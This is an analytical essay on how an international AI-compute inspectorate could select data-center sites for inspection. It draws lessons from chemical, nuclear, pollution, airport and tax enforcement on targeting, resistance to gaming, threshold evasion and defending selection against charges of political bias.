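When violations are rare, random visits mostly go to compliant sites. If six of the 300 sites were in violation, 50 random visits would find only one of them on average. An operator that needed only a few weeks for a banned run would have a good chance of finishing before an inspector came. Targeting is more likely to catch such an operator if an indicator points to the site in time.

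### From thousands of small firms to a few hundred state-backed sites

The arithmetic of base rates and random samples applies to any kind of site. So does the selective-data problem, which may be worse for AI because an inspectorate would have so few results to learn from. The Indian experiment gives some reason to expect that targeting can outperform random selection, even with imperfect information, when a few sites cause most of the harm.

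The size of the gains is much less likely to carry over to AI facilities. The water-pollution models covered more than 300,000 facilities and had a long record of past inspections. The hazardous-waste model had plenty of violations to learn from. According to an audit by the EPA's inspector general, cited in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Watchdog*, inspectors found violations at 4,661 of the 5,499 large waste producers they visited from 2020 to 2024, or 85%. Many were presumably less serious than the severe violations that the model predicted. By contrast, the OPCW's early inspections of ordinary chemical plants found no violations.

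Small firms also break rules for different reasons than a state-backed AI site would. Many are careless or short of money, and a careless firm may leave the same traces year after year, which a model can learn. A state-backed site might cheat once, after long preparation and with help from the government that files its declarations, so its past record could be perfect. An unexplained gap in suppliers' records would be a better indicator than the site's inspection history, because the gap doesn't depend on the operator having been caught before.

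Testing the indicators would also take much longer. The EPA could compare its own choices with a model's because it makes more than a thousand of these inspections a year. Suppose flagged AI sites had a hit rate of 11% and random ones 2%. An inspectorate would need about 120 visits of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 50 visits a year, that would take almost five years, and by then most of the accelerators it had counted in the first year might be obsolete.

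## What happens when operators know the selection criteria?

In the 1,000-site example, 12 of the 20 violators have a supply flag, and so do 98 compliant sites. Suppose the violators learn that the flag attracts inspectors and adapt, so that only two of them still have it. Compliant operators have little reason to change, so their 98 flags remain. Inspectors who make 50 visits a year to the 100 flagged sites now find one violator a year on average (50 × 2 ÷ 100), compared with about 5.5 before, which is no more than they would find by choosing sites at random.

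The effect on deterrence is even worse. The other 18 violators face no risk, since inspectors visit only flagged sites. If the inspectorate instead made 40 visits to flagged sites and drew ten at random from the 900 unflagged ones, it would still find one violator a year on average (0.8 at flagged sites and 0.2 at unflagged ones), but every unflagged site would face about a 1.1% chance of inspection each year. Moving those ten visits would have reduced the average by about one violator a year before the violators adapted, but it no longer reduces it once they have.

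A risk of 1.1% is still so small that, by the earlier rule for deterrence, an operator's loss if caught would have to be 90 times its gain from cheating. An alternative is to keep the criteria secret so that violators can't adapt to them.

### Learning a secret profile by probing

From 1999, American airports used a system called CAPS, which compared passengers with a secret profile and picked some for a thorough search. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, argues that terrorists could evade the system without knowing the profile, because passengers notice when they are searched. A terrorist group could send members on harmless trips, see which of them weren't picked, and choose one of those for the attack.

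In their example, an airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, an attacker always has an 8% chance of a thorough search. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker who knows that he doesn't fit the profile has only a 2% chance. They assume that a thorough search catches 75% of attackers and the ordinary check 25%:

Random selection: 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

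Profile, after unlimited probing: 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

In simulations of 7,000 attacks for each combination of profile and number of probing trips, the profile did worse than random selection once the group waited for four trips without a flag before attacking. By six trips, the profile was useless. Making it more accurate changed little.

The loss is only three percentage points, though, and the 75% and 25% are arbitrary. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, doubt that a group can always find another member whom the system will rate independently of the others. They also show that a trial run can prevent an attack. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of fitting the profile. His chance of success is 15% if he fits it and 80% if he doesn't, and he attacks only if he thinks his chance is at least 25%. Without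 a trial run, he estimates his chance at 41% and attacks. With one, he gives up if the system flags him, so the chance of a successful attack falls to 32% (0.4 × 80%).

Probing would take much longer at AI sites, because an operator has to wait for the year's inspections, while a passenger gets an answer from each trip. In the original illustration, a flagged site has a 45% chance of a visit each year, so one year without a visit is only weak evidence that a site isn't flagged. The chance that a flagged site goes unvisited falls to about 5% after five years. A government could learn faster, because it sees every visit on its territory.

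The airport argument also depends on the score staying the same between the trial run and the attack. A score based on a site's location, owner or declared use would stay the same, but one based on unexplained gaps in supply records may change, because the violation may create such a gap. An operator that was never selected for inspection during five years of compliance still doesn't know how its site will score once it starts to cheat. Probing is therefore a serious threat to a score based on fixed characteristics, but a much smaller threat to one based on traces of violations.

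Both papers favour better basic checks for everyone. If the ordinary airport check caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, random selection would catch about 43% overall. Changing the selection rule would improve the result far less in this example. For AI, a basic check could mean comparing every declared site's serial numbers with suppliers' lists each year, whether or not inspectors visit.

### When to announce what inspectors will check

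*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the example of speeding drivers to explain when an authority should reveal what it will check. Police should hide if there are enough of them for a small chance of a fine to slow everyone down. With too few police, hiding deters nobody, so they should announce where they are and at least slow drivers down there.

If inspectors secretly choose 50 of 1,000 AI sites at random, each site has a 5% chance of inspection. If operators caught cheating would lose 30 times what they could gain, the expected loss is 1.5 times the gain, so they all have a reason to comply. Announcing the 50 sites in advance would remove that reason for the other 950. But if operators would lose only ten times their gain, the expected loss is half the gain, so the secret draw deters none of them, while announcing the 50 sites would deter the operators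 of those sites.

The inspectorate could do better by announcing a list of 400 sites and drawing the 50 it inspects from that list. Each listed site would then have a 12.5% chance of a visit and an expected loss of 1.25 times its gain, so the same budget would deter 400 operators. It could pick a new list at random each year. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that short periods of intense policing can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime, even when the police choose the targets at random.

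This works for speeding because the harm adds up driver by driver, so 40% fewer speeders is a real improvement. It works much less well for a banned training run, because the 600 unlisted sites would know they were safe for a year, and a developer that controlled one could do the run there. A published list would better suit minor violations, such as late or careless declarations.

Lazear applies the same reasoning to school tests, arguing that students who find learning hard may not study at all unless they know exactly what the test will cover. The AI operators most like these students are those that would give up the most by complying, probably the developers with the largest sites. An inspectorate could tell these operators that inspectors will come every year and count every accelerator, without revealing the date. It could use a secret draw for operators with less to gain from breaking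 the rules, since a small chance of inspection may be enough to make them comply.

### How polluters and regulators have behaved

Air pollution monitoring in the United States shows what can happen when monitoring dates are public. The Environmental Protection Agency lets many sites measure particulate pollution only once every six days, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 and found that pollution around these sites was 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. Sites with daily monitoring showed no such gap, and the gap disappeared where the agency retired a monitor.

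The average gap is small, but it was much larger when the stakes were high. It exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution was close to the legal limit, and was almost zero after a period of clean air. Local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, they were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day. Federal penalties fall on whole counties, so local officials had their own reasons to want good readings.

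A government that hosts AI sites would be in a similar position. It would have its own reasons to want a clean result and would probably know about a visit before the inspectors arrived. Short notice would limit what an operator could change, and would help most with forbidden uses, because an operator can stop a training run faster than it can remove a hall of accelerators. The inspectorate could also copy Zou's method by comparing a site's power use around each visit with its use in other weeks, if it had a meter that the operator didn't control.

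Continuous monitoring would remove the gap but cost more. Zou cites 1993 agency figures that put the yearly cost of a particulate monitoring site at about $21,000 with measurements every sixth day and $41,000 with daily measurements.

Operators can also leave gaps in the data. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) presents a test for whether local governments skip measurements when they expect bad air. In an interview with Resources, Zou described how the US acid rain programme discourages such gaps. If a power plant's data fall below a required level of completeness, the agency fills the gaps with the highest recent reading. Plants then have no reason to lose data, and very little is missing. An AI inspectorate could likewise replace a missing power reading with the highest the site could plausibly have produced.

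Duflo and colleagues offer more encouraging evidence for targeting. They estimated that the Indian regulator's own choices had a threefold advantage over random inspections. But they didn't compare secret criteria with published ones, so their estimate doesn't show how much secrecy contributed. The criteria may not have stayed fully secret anyway, since a plant that received ten visits a year could surely guess why.

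If the cheapest way for a plant to avoid inspectors is to pollute less, the regulator should be happy for every plant to know the selection criteria. Publishing a criterion becomes dangerous when faking the indicator costs less than complying.

### Which indicators are hardest to fake?

The ranking below, from hardest to easiest, is a judgement. Nobody appears to have measured these costs for AI sites.

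| Indicator | Outsiders who would have to cooperate | Cost of a convincing fake |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator counts matched to suppliers' serial numbers | Chip maker, server builder and distributors, often in several countries | Very high |
| Tips and interviews | Every employee, technician and vendor who knows | High at large sites, low at small ones |
| Power use and visible cooling equipment | Utility, builders and equipment suppliers | High at large sites, much lower at small ones |
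| Customer records | The tenant, and perhaps a reseller | Moderate |
| Ownership records | Someone willing to act as the owner on paper | Low |
| Declared use and the operator's own logs | Nobody | Very low |

The number of outsiders matters because any of them might refuse, make a mistake or talk. Scher and colleagues point out that building and running a data center involves researchers, operators, cooling technicians, hardware vendors and many others. They suggest that international inspectors interview a few of these people to spot-check what governments report. Baker and colleagues add that data centers contain many specialised components besides accelerators, so the suppliers of those components also hold useful records.

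But outsiders are a safeguard only if they are independent of the violator. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, takes as its worst case a government that colludes with all its domestic companies. In that case, a national utility, a local builder and the company registry count as one party. A chip maker in another country counts separately, which is another reason to put supply records first. Scher and Thiergart cite a count of fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips, so an inspectorate could realistically get records from all of them. If a country makes its own AI chips, supply records would deserve less trust unless inspectors also monitored its factories.

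An inspectorate should weight each indicator by how well it would work once operators know about it. For example, declared use might distinguish violators from compliant sites very well in the first year but not at all in the third.

### Staying just below a threshold

Size is hard to fake if inspectors count the hardware, but an operator can choose a size that attracts less attention. Laws still rely on training-compute thresholds. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that this is mainly because the thresholds are an easy but imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

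*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) gives the behaviour a formal definition. If θ is the legal threshold and r is the risk of a firm's conduct, "boundary compliance" means that

0 ≤ θ − r ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin. Applied to the size of a site, with a threshold of 1,000 H100s and a margin of 50, it would cover every site with 950 to 1,000. One of the paper's hypotheses is that moving the threshold after firms cluster below it can simply start the search again around the new one.

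For AI, the greater worry is an operator that splits its accelerators among many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) models a well-resourced developer that keeps every cluster below the reporting threshold, even when that threshold is as low as the 16 H100s proposed by Scher and colleagues. Scher and Thiergart note that other researchers call this "structured training", after a similar practice in finance. These small sites would also be the hardest to find from outside.

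A fixed threshold also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a threshold of 1,000 H100s would have to drop to about 110 after two years to cover the same capability.

The AI score sketched earlier, modelled on the chemical one, is badly affected by this problem. A site that grew from 999 to 1,000 H100s on one fast network would triple its size factor and multiply its network factor by seven, so its score would rise 21-fold. Its operator would have a strong reason to stop at 999. If the score rose in proportion to computing power instead, the extra accelerator would raise it by 0.1%. The inspectorate could also add together sites with the same owner or main tenant, as the American rule on remote access does for linked data centers.

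An unusual number of sites just below the size at which inspections become more frequent would be worth investigating. If that threshold were 1,000 H100s, and 40 sites declared 900 to 999 while only ten declared 1,000 to 1,099 (invented figures), the inspectorate could move some visits to the lower group. It shouldn't accuse any one of those sites, because staying below a threshold is legal and may only be a way to avoid paperwork. The inspectorate would see the pattern only if operators had to declare sites well below the threshold.

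### What each remedy would cost

**Keeping the risk score's weights secret** makes it harder for an operator to work out which changes would lower its score, but it also reduces accountability. Operators can't challenge mistakes they can't see, outside researchers can't test whether the weights work, and outsiders can't tell a biased or lazy choice from a clever one. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain in an international body whose staff come from rival states. Even without a leak, the pattern of visits would gradually reveal the strongest criteria.

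The inspectorate could recover some accountability by publishing the list of indicators and keeping only the weights confidential. Before each year's draw, it could also publish a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code computed from them, and mix in a random secret so that the code reveals nothing useful about them. When it released the weights and the secret a few years later, anyone could check that they matched the code. Cankaya proposes the same technique for records of what accelerators have computed. Publishing the hash would stop officials from rewriting the criteria after the draw, but an operator with a complaint would still have to wait years for an answer.

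**Published weights with a random draw** avoid that delay. The OPCW publishes its formula, and a chemical plant that knows its score still can't rule out a visit. Outsiders can recalculate the chances and find errors. But every operator also knows which facts would lower its chance of inspection, and by how much. Publication is therefore safest when the weights rest on facts that are hard to fake and even the lowest-scoring sites have a meaningful chance of inspection.

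Changing the weights makes past visits a less reliable guide to future ones. But an inspectorate that changes its weights every year can't easily tell whether a lower hit rate reflects better compliance or worse weights. Outside review also slows changes. Chakrabarti and Strauss inferred that the airport profile stayed the same for long periods because the Justice Department reviewed it only periodically. Member states could approve a range for each weight in advance and let the inspectorate draw the year's values at random within it. The ranges would have to be wide enough to change which sites rank highest, and governments would argue about them.

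**Records from third parties** make the indicators harder to fake, whether or not the weights are public. But suppliers, utilities and customers have to share commercial secrets, and someone has to check that they are honest. In another experiment in Gujarat, *Truth telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues) found that letting plants choose and pay their own auditors encouraged corruption and false reports, and that independent auditors reported more accurately. An AI inspectorate should therefore choose the auditors itself and pay them from a common fund. It would need a larger budget, and operators would lose control over who sees their records.

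Choosing a share of inspections at random works even if operators know every criterion and can fake every indicator. The drawback is that these inspections miss violators that targeting would have found while the flag still worked. In the illustration, the random share gives each unflagged site only about a 5% chance of inspection over five years. If the list had 300 sites, the same ten visits would give each site at least a 3% chance each year.

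Random checks within a site can be much stronger. Cankaya notes that a cheat who wants to stay hidden has to escape every check. If 1% of a site's computing records concealed forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one, although inspectors would still have to recognise it. They would also have to decide whether a mismatch was due to cheating or a malfunction. Cankaya warns that deterrence weakens if an operator can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, and that an agreement could collapse if inspectors treated every bug as cheating. Governments would need to agree on how to tell the two apart before the first inspection.

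## How can selection be defended against charges of political bias?

Governments alleging bias can object that most inspections fall on a few countries, that the selection criteria are proxies for nationality, or that a rival's intelligence service chose the target. Each objection needs its own answer, because an inspectorate could visit every country at the same rate and still act on a tip that a hostile government invented.

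### How many inspections each country gets

The OPCW can answer the complaint about numbers with its published figures. Two of its five regional groups, Asia and "Western Europe and Other States", had about 89% of the OCPF sites eligible for inspection in 2020 and about 83% of the 169 inspections planned for that year. A site in one of the other three regions was therefore about 1.7 times as likely to be on the plan as a site in those two.

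In 2003 the complaint came from developing countries. The head of the OPCW's industry verification branch said they felt that OCPF inspections unfairly targeted them, according to a leaked American cable (U.S. Embassy The Hague, 2003). Their complaint had some basis, because the lottery then drew a country first, which favoured plants in countries that had few. In 2008, when the Secretariat stopped doing this, a greater share of inspections went to Asia and the Western group, according to U.S. State Department's *CWC* (2009), a cable of instructions to American delegates.

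The old method treated countries equally, and the new one came closer to treating plants equally. An AI inspectorate could also make visits proportional to computing power. In the invented list of 300 sites in 32 countries, one country has half the sites. If it also had 70% of the computing power, it would get one or two of 50 visits if every country had an equal share, 25 if every site did, and 35 if visits were proportional to computing power.

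No statistic can show which basis for allocating inspections is fair. Governments have to choose one when they negotiate the agreement, before they know which sites will look suspicious. Computing power seems the best basis, because a site needs it to break the rules. But the United States would then receive most of the inspections, and it might insist on a cap.

A cap on visits per country answers only complaints about the number of visits, and it has a serious drawback. If inspectors used up a country's allowance by September, every operator there would know it was safe from inspection until January. The inspectorate could reduce this problem by saving a few visits for December. The agreement could also apply the cap only to routine visits, so that a large unexplained gap in the supply records would still justify an extra one.

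### Letting governments nominate sites

Under the chemical treaty, proposals by member states are supposed to influence the lottery. U.S. Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* (2004), a cable about a workshop held that February, describes a way to do this that Switzerland and the United States worked out. Each government could divide 100 points among sites however it liked, and the average of all the submissions would count in the lottery. The Secretariat would also assign 100 points, based on its own information, with at most 5% going to any one site and 15% to any one country. A third weighting would reflect the number of sites in each country.

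Few governments could study the declarations of about 4,000 sites, so the Americans suggested simple rules. A government might give all its points to plants making phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine chemicals in the five countries on its borders. Or it might give them to the ten countries with the most sites, or copy the Secretariat's choices. A government using the first rule would be naming its neighbours as suspects every year.

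Delegates also worried about collusion. If five governments gave all their points to one country and nobody else gave it any, that country would average 50 points out of 100 with ten governments taking part, but only 20 with 25 governments and 5 with 100. The plan therefore gave nominations their full weight only if at least 25 governments submitted them. That might have been hard to achieve, since only 15 of about 45 people at the workshop filled in a trial form.

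Italy objected that the process could become political if the Secretariat and governments could assign points against individual countries. Averaging only partly answers this objection, because it limits what a small group can achieve but each submission still lists the countries that one government suspects. Brazil insisted that any method respect the treaty's confidentiality rules. India asked why the lottery should draw a country before a site, and why the same weights should apply at both stages.

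U.S. Embassy The Hague's *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC): Achieving U.S. Goals (and Avoiding Iran)* (2007) describes three years of "fruitless consultations", after which the United States asked the Director-General to change the method without waiting for agreement. Mathematics was probably not the main obstacle, although the 2007 cable blames diplomats who were "hopeless at mathematics". The 2004 cable says that the workshop had helped delegates understand the method and that serious political issues remained.

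Both cables come from a sponsor of the plan. The OPCW's 2011 description of its method, which still left out states' proposals, doesn't mention the 100 points or the threshold of 25.

Averaging would work even less well in an AI agreement with only ten members. If three of them put all 100 of their points on one country and the others gave it none, the average would be 30. The inspectorate could use the median instead, which would be zero, but that would also discard a true warning if only one government were able to give it. The inspectorate would do better to treat each nomination as a tip and judge the evidence behind it, rather than count it as a vote.

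### How the IAEA adapts inspections to each state

The IAEA goes further than the OPCW by adapting its inspections to each country. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood, who was an IAEA lawyer for many years and defends the approach, explains how it began. Until 1991 the agency assessed each nuclear facility separately and concentrated on what governments had declared. After Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, the agency began assessing all the information it had about a country together. This also saved effort, because the agency could inspect some power reactors once a year instead of four times if it was satisfied that the country had no undeclared reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used fuel).

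The agency calls this the state-level concept. It met no serious challenge until 2012, when Russia objected. Other countries shared some of Russia's concerns. They feared political and subjective judgements, wanted clearer definitions of what information would count, and asked what authority staff had to proceed without approval from the agency's Board or General Conference. Rockwood found the challenge surprising because Russia had supported the earlier reforms. Russia is also a nuclear-weapon state, so it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement, the kind that covers all of a country's peaceful nuclear material. But she acknowledges that a perceived lack of transparency had fed the distrust.

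The IAEA's first reply, *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), did not end the dispute. Its staff then held six technical meetings with member states and wrote a much longer reply, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it, the agency promises that the approach creates no new rights or obligations, that staff will consult each country, and that procedures will be uniform and non-discriminatory for all countries with the same type of agreement.

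The document names six factors that can differ between countries:

- the type of agreement, and the conclusion the agency has drawn about the country
- the country's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of its system for accounting for nuclear material
- the agency's ability to use certain inspection measures there
- the nature and scope of the country's cooperation
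- the agency's past experience in the country

Outsiders could check some of these factors fairly easily, such as the type of agreement. Cooperation and past experience depend much more on inspectors' opinions, so a critic would look for bias there.

The promise of equal treatment covers only procedures, so two countries that go through the same procedure can end up with very different numbers of inspections. It also applies only among countries with the same type of agreement. In nuclear-weapon states with voluntary agreements, safeguards apply only at selected facilities. The countries with the most AI computing power might ask for a similar exemption, which no selection formula could make up for.

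The agency kept the approach despite the dispute. In 2014 it had plans tailored to 53 countries, and it finished updating them in 2016, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. An AI inspectorate could avoid much of the argument over authority if governments listed the permitted country-level factors in the agreement. It could also limit "cooperation" to facts that outsiders can check, such as the number of days a government took to admit inspectors.

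### Can a rule that ignores nationality be biased?

A score that leaves out nationality can still treat countries differently. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so its selection rules can't use it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) estimated race from names and neighbourhoods and found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Most of the difference arose among people who claimed the earned income tax credit, a benefit for workers on low incomes.

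They then simulated other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. Looking for the largest amounts of underreported tax would not have led to more audits of Black claimants. Trying to minimise audits that led to no change tended to increase Black claimants' audit rate, as did looking for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underreported tax. The disparity therefore depended partly on what the IRS was trying to achieve.

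An AI inspectorate could make the same mistake by pursuing a high hit rate. If every paperwork error counted as a violation, the easiest way to raise the rate would be to inspect small operators in countries with poor record-keeping. Ranking sites by how much computing power might be missing would instead send more inspectors to large campuses, most of them in rich countries. The choice of rule would therefore affect which countries are inspected, even though neither rule mentions nationality.

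### Why hit rates are a weak test of bias

A government that suspects bias may compare hit rates, the share of visits that find violations. If the rate is lower in country B than in country A, inspectors may seem to be visiting B on weaker evidence. The invented cases below show how this comparison can mislead. They assume the inspectorate knows the exact chance of a violation at each site.

| Rule | Country | Sites visited | Average violations found | Hit rate |
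|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair: visit sites with at least a 10% chance in both countries | A | 10 with a 50% chance, 10 with a 12% chance | 6.2 | 31% |
| | B | 20 with a 12% chance | 2.4 | 12% |
| Biased: require a 10% chance in A but only 5% in B | A | 20 with a 12% chance | 2.4 | 12% |
| | B | 3 with a 50% chance, 20 with a 6% chance | 2.7 | 12% |

Under the fair rule, the hit rates differ because A happens to have some very suspicious sites. Under the biased rule, the hit rates are the same even though inspectors need only half as much evidence to visit a site in B as in A. This is because the three obvious violators in B raise its hit rate, which offsets the weak evidence against the other 20 sites.

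Real inspections would add further problems. When violations are rare, most countries have a hit rate of zero, as every country did in the OPCW's early OCPF inspections. Inspectors may also search harder in a country they distrust, which would raise its hit rate and make the extra visits look justified.

A better test is to compare how often the rule flags compliant sites in each country. Suppose A and B have 150 declared sites each, and the rule flags 15 in A and 45 in B. B's government calls this bias, while the inspectorate replies that B has more violators. Random visits can help settle the argument. If inspectors visited 40 randomly chosen sites in B and found no violations, they could be 95% confident that B had at most nine violators. At least 36 of the 45 flags would then be false alarms, compared with at most 15 in A.

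That would show an unequal burden on compliant sites, but not what caused it. B's sites might be newer, for example, and new sites may have more accelerators in transit. The inspectorate should compare sites of similar age and size, find the indicator responsible, and drop it if it detects too few violations to justify the false alarms.

The test needs a lot of random visits. If the inspectorate made ten a year, spread evenly over a list of 300 sites, about five would be in B, so 40 visits there would take eight years. To gather enough sooner, it could pool countries with similar industries or ask each of the largest host countries to accept more random visits early on. A country that expects to complain about bias has a good reason to accept them, because random visits are its best source of evidence.

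### When a rival's intelligence service supplies the lead

Nuclear and weapons inspectors have often used intelligence from governments with a stake in the result. Their position was strongest when they could confirm a lead with their own evidence.

In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples taken by IAEA inspectors pointed to several operations over several years. The United States also gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. That waste could have shown how much plutonium the country had really made. The agency asked to visit both sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and complained that the agency was relying on intelligence from a hostile country.

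The charge of bias was weak, because the agency's own samples had already contradicted North Korea's declaration. The American images mainly showed inspectors where to look next. The evidence persuaded the agency's Board, which called access "essential and urgent", as Rockwood recounts. But North Korea didn't let inspectors into the sites, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

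The Security Council created UNSCOM in 1991 to help disarm Iraq. UNSCOM relied on governments to lend it experts and supply intelligence, including photographs from an American U-2 aircraft. In one of its greatest successes, it had found by 1995 that Iraq couldn't account for about 17 tonnes of imported growth medium, which laboratories use to grow bacteria. That July, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents. Searching accelerator records for an unexplained gap is a similar method.

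Iraq had long accused inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN inspection body, of spying. In January 1999, Weiner's New York Times article *U.S. Spied on Iraq Under U.N. Cover, Officials Now Say* reported that American officials had acknowledged placing spies on the inspection teams. UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied letting anyone misuse the organization. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors worked for the United Nations instead of being on loan from governments. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return.

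Blix later said that UNMOVIC followed up many tips before the 2003 war, found something at only three sites, and found no weapons of mass destruction at any of them. The IAEA also looked for signs that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and found none. Rockwood points out that its conclusion proved correct. Inspectors show their independence from a powerful government when they report that they did not find what its tips alleged, although in this case the war went ahead anyway.

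In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment site at Natanz in Iran, which IAEA inspectors visited the following year. Later leads came from governments hostile to Iran. In 2011 the IAEA published a report on possible weapons work, based on its own findings and information from more than ten countries. The agency judged the information credible overall, while Iran said the documents were forged.

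In 2018 Israel took a large archive of nuclear records from Tehran and publicly named a warehouse in the city's Turquzabad district. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency took samples there in 2019 and found particles of processed uranium, which Iran never explained to the agency's satisfaction. Israel had an obvious interest in the result, but the agency found the particles in samples it had collected itself.

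On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack and of passing information to Israel, which the agency denied. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. These cases only partly support this. The accused governments still dismissed the findings, but the samples gave other governments a reason to believe them.

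An AI inspectorate could follow a similar rule. A government's tip would be enough to start checks of supplier records, satellite images and power use. Before sending a team, inspectors would need supporting evidence from at least one source that government didn't control. This would protect countries from invented tips, but inspectors would miss some real violations that only one intelligence service could detect. The inspectorate could keep those sites in the random draw.

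According to U.S. Embassy The Hague, OPCW officials said in 2003 that some governments had reacted badly to questions based on public information. The agreement should therefore list the kinds of outside information that inspectors may use.

Inspectors also need to control what information leaves the organisation. Their reports on a data center could show an enemy where its power supply and cooling equipment are, and after the attack on the Amazon site in Bahrain, governments will take that risk seriously. Blix's refusal to share information in return is a good model. An AI inspectorate should also employ its inspectors directly and record everyone who opens a site's file.

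A right of reply would help operators correct mistakes, but its timing should depend on the suspicion. If the suspicion concerns a gap in supply records, the inspectorate could describe the gap and give the operator ten days to explain it. Many gaps would be explained without a visit, and an operator would struggle to move thousands of accelerators in that time without leaving new records. If the suspicion concerns a forbidden training run, even one day's warning might let the operator stop the run and alter the logs, so it should reply only after inspectors have arrived and copied the records. In both cases the operator needs to know the factual claim, but not who made it.

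### Can automatic triggers replace accusations?

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request these inspections when a great power backs the suspected violator. They therefore want anomalies in the monitoring data to trigger inspections automatically.

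The OPCW's record supports part of their argument. But if nobody has ever requested a challenge inspection, countries without a powerful patron have escaped them too. A broader reason for the lack of requests seems to be that states fear making an open accusation. In 2003 India's ambassador told American officials that a challenge inspection would be a major political event because it would show a lack of trust, according to the U.S. Embassy in The Hague. States have also been able to ask the OPCW for special missions instead, as they did in Syria and elsewhere, which were not formally challenge inspections.

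Automatic triggers would help with either problem, because no government would have to make an accusation. They would also move the political argument to an earlier stage, when governments decide what counts as an anomaly. Suppose an inspectorate tests data from 300 sites every month, and the test wrongly flags 1% of compliant sites. It would produce about 36 false triggers a year, enough to use up most of an annual limit of 50 visits. Reducing that to three a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 1,200, and a test that strict would miss more real violations.

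Governments would probably argue for whichever threshold for triggering an inspection suited their interests. Those hosting many sites would want a high threshold, while their rivals would want a low one. Governments should therefore agree in advance on a limit for false triggers and let technical staff choose the threshold that meets it, using data with country names removed. An inspectorate could also run the system for a year without sending inspectors, to see how often it would have triggered an inspection.

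The source of the data matters just as much. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest four kinds:

| Data | Who would probably supply it | How it could bias the triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Power-grid records | The host country's utilities | A government could order them to hide an anomaly |
| Semiconductor export records | Exporting countries and chip companies | They could exaggerate shipments to a rival or omit shipments to a friend |
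| Patterns in the use of cloud services | Cloud companies, many of them American | Coverage would be best where these companies operate |
| Data volunteered by operators | Cooperative operators | Only those who volunteer could set off an alarm |

If sharing data can only lead to extra inspections, a sensible operator won't share it. The agreement should therefore make the data compulsory for every site above a certain size and treat missing data as an anomaly. At least two independent kinds of data should also point to a site before it is inspected, so that a false export record can't trigger an inspection by itself.

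States could add satellite and signals data, but they would need assurance that other members wouldn't block its collection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 33 arms control treaties and found ten clauses that forbid interference with such monitoring, all of them in bilateral treaties. A multilateral AI agreement would therefore have no multilateral precedent among those treaties for such a clause.

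History gives some reason to doubt that many states would accept strong triggers. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification, counting automatic inspections as one of six factors. The scores depend on weights they chose. The highest were 59 for START I and 57 for New START, both between Washington and Moscow. They find that agreements among many states have weaker verification, even for equally dangerous weapons. Open Skies, a treaty among many countries that allowed observation flights over one another's territory, is an encouraging exception. It scored 36, above the average for treaties on high-risk weapons, because of its automatic triggers and depth of access.

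States might accept automatic inspection triggers more readily if they could stop an obviously mistaken inspection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW's Executive Council can block a challenge inspection within 12 hours if three-quarters of its members vote to do so. The same rule could apply to automatic inspections. A powerful state that wanted to protect a suspect would then need many other states to vote openly with it.

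### Opening the rule to outside checks

These protections do little if the inspectorate can ignore its own rule without anyone noticing. An outside auditor should receive the weights, the site data and the record of each draw, and recalculate the selection. The auditor could also change only the country listed for each site. If a site's score changed, nationality would be affecting it directly. This test wouldn't detect an indicator that stands in for nationality, so the auditor would also need to compare false alarms between countries.

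A single auditor could also be suspected of national bias. A panel of three could include one member chosen by the countries with the most computing power, one chosen by the other countries, and one chosen by the first two members. Each could run the same calculation separately. The panel would be least useful when the decision relied on secret intelligence, because its members could confirm that inspectors had a second source but might not be allowed to assess the intelligence itself.

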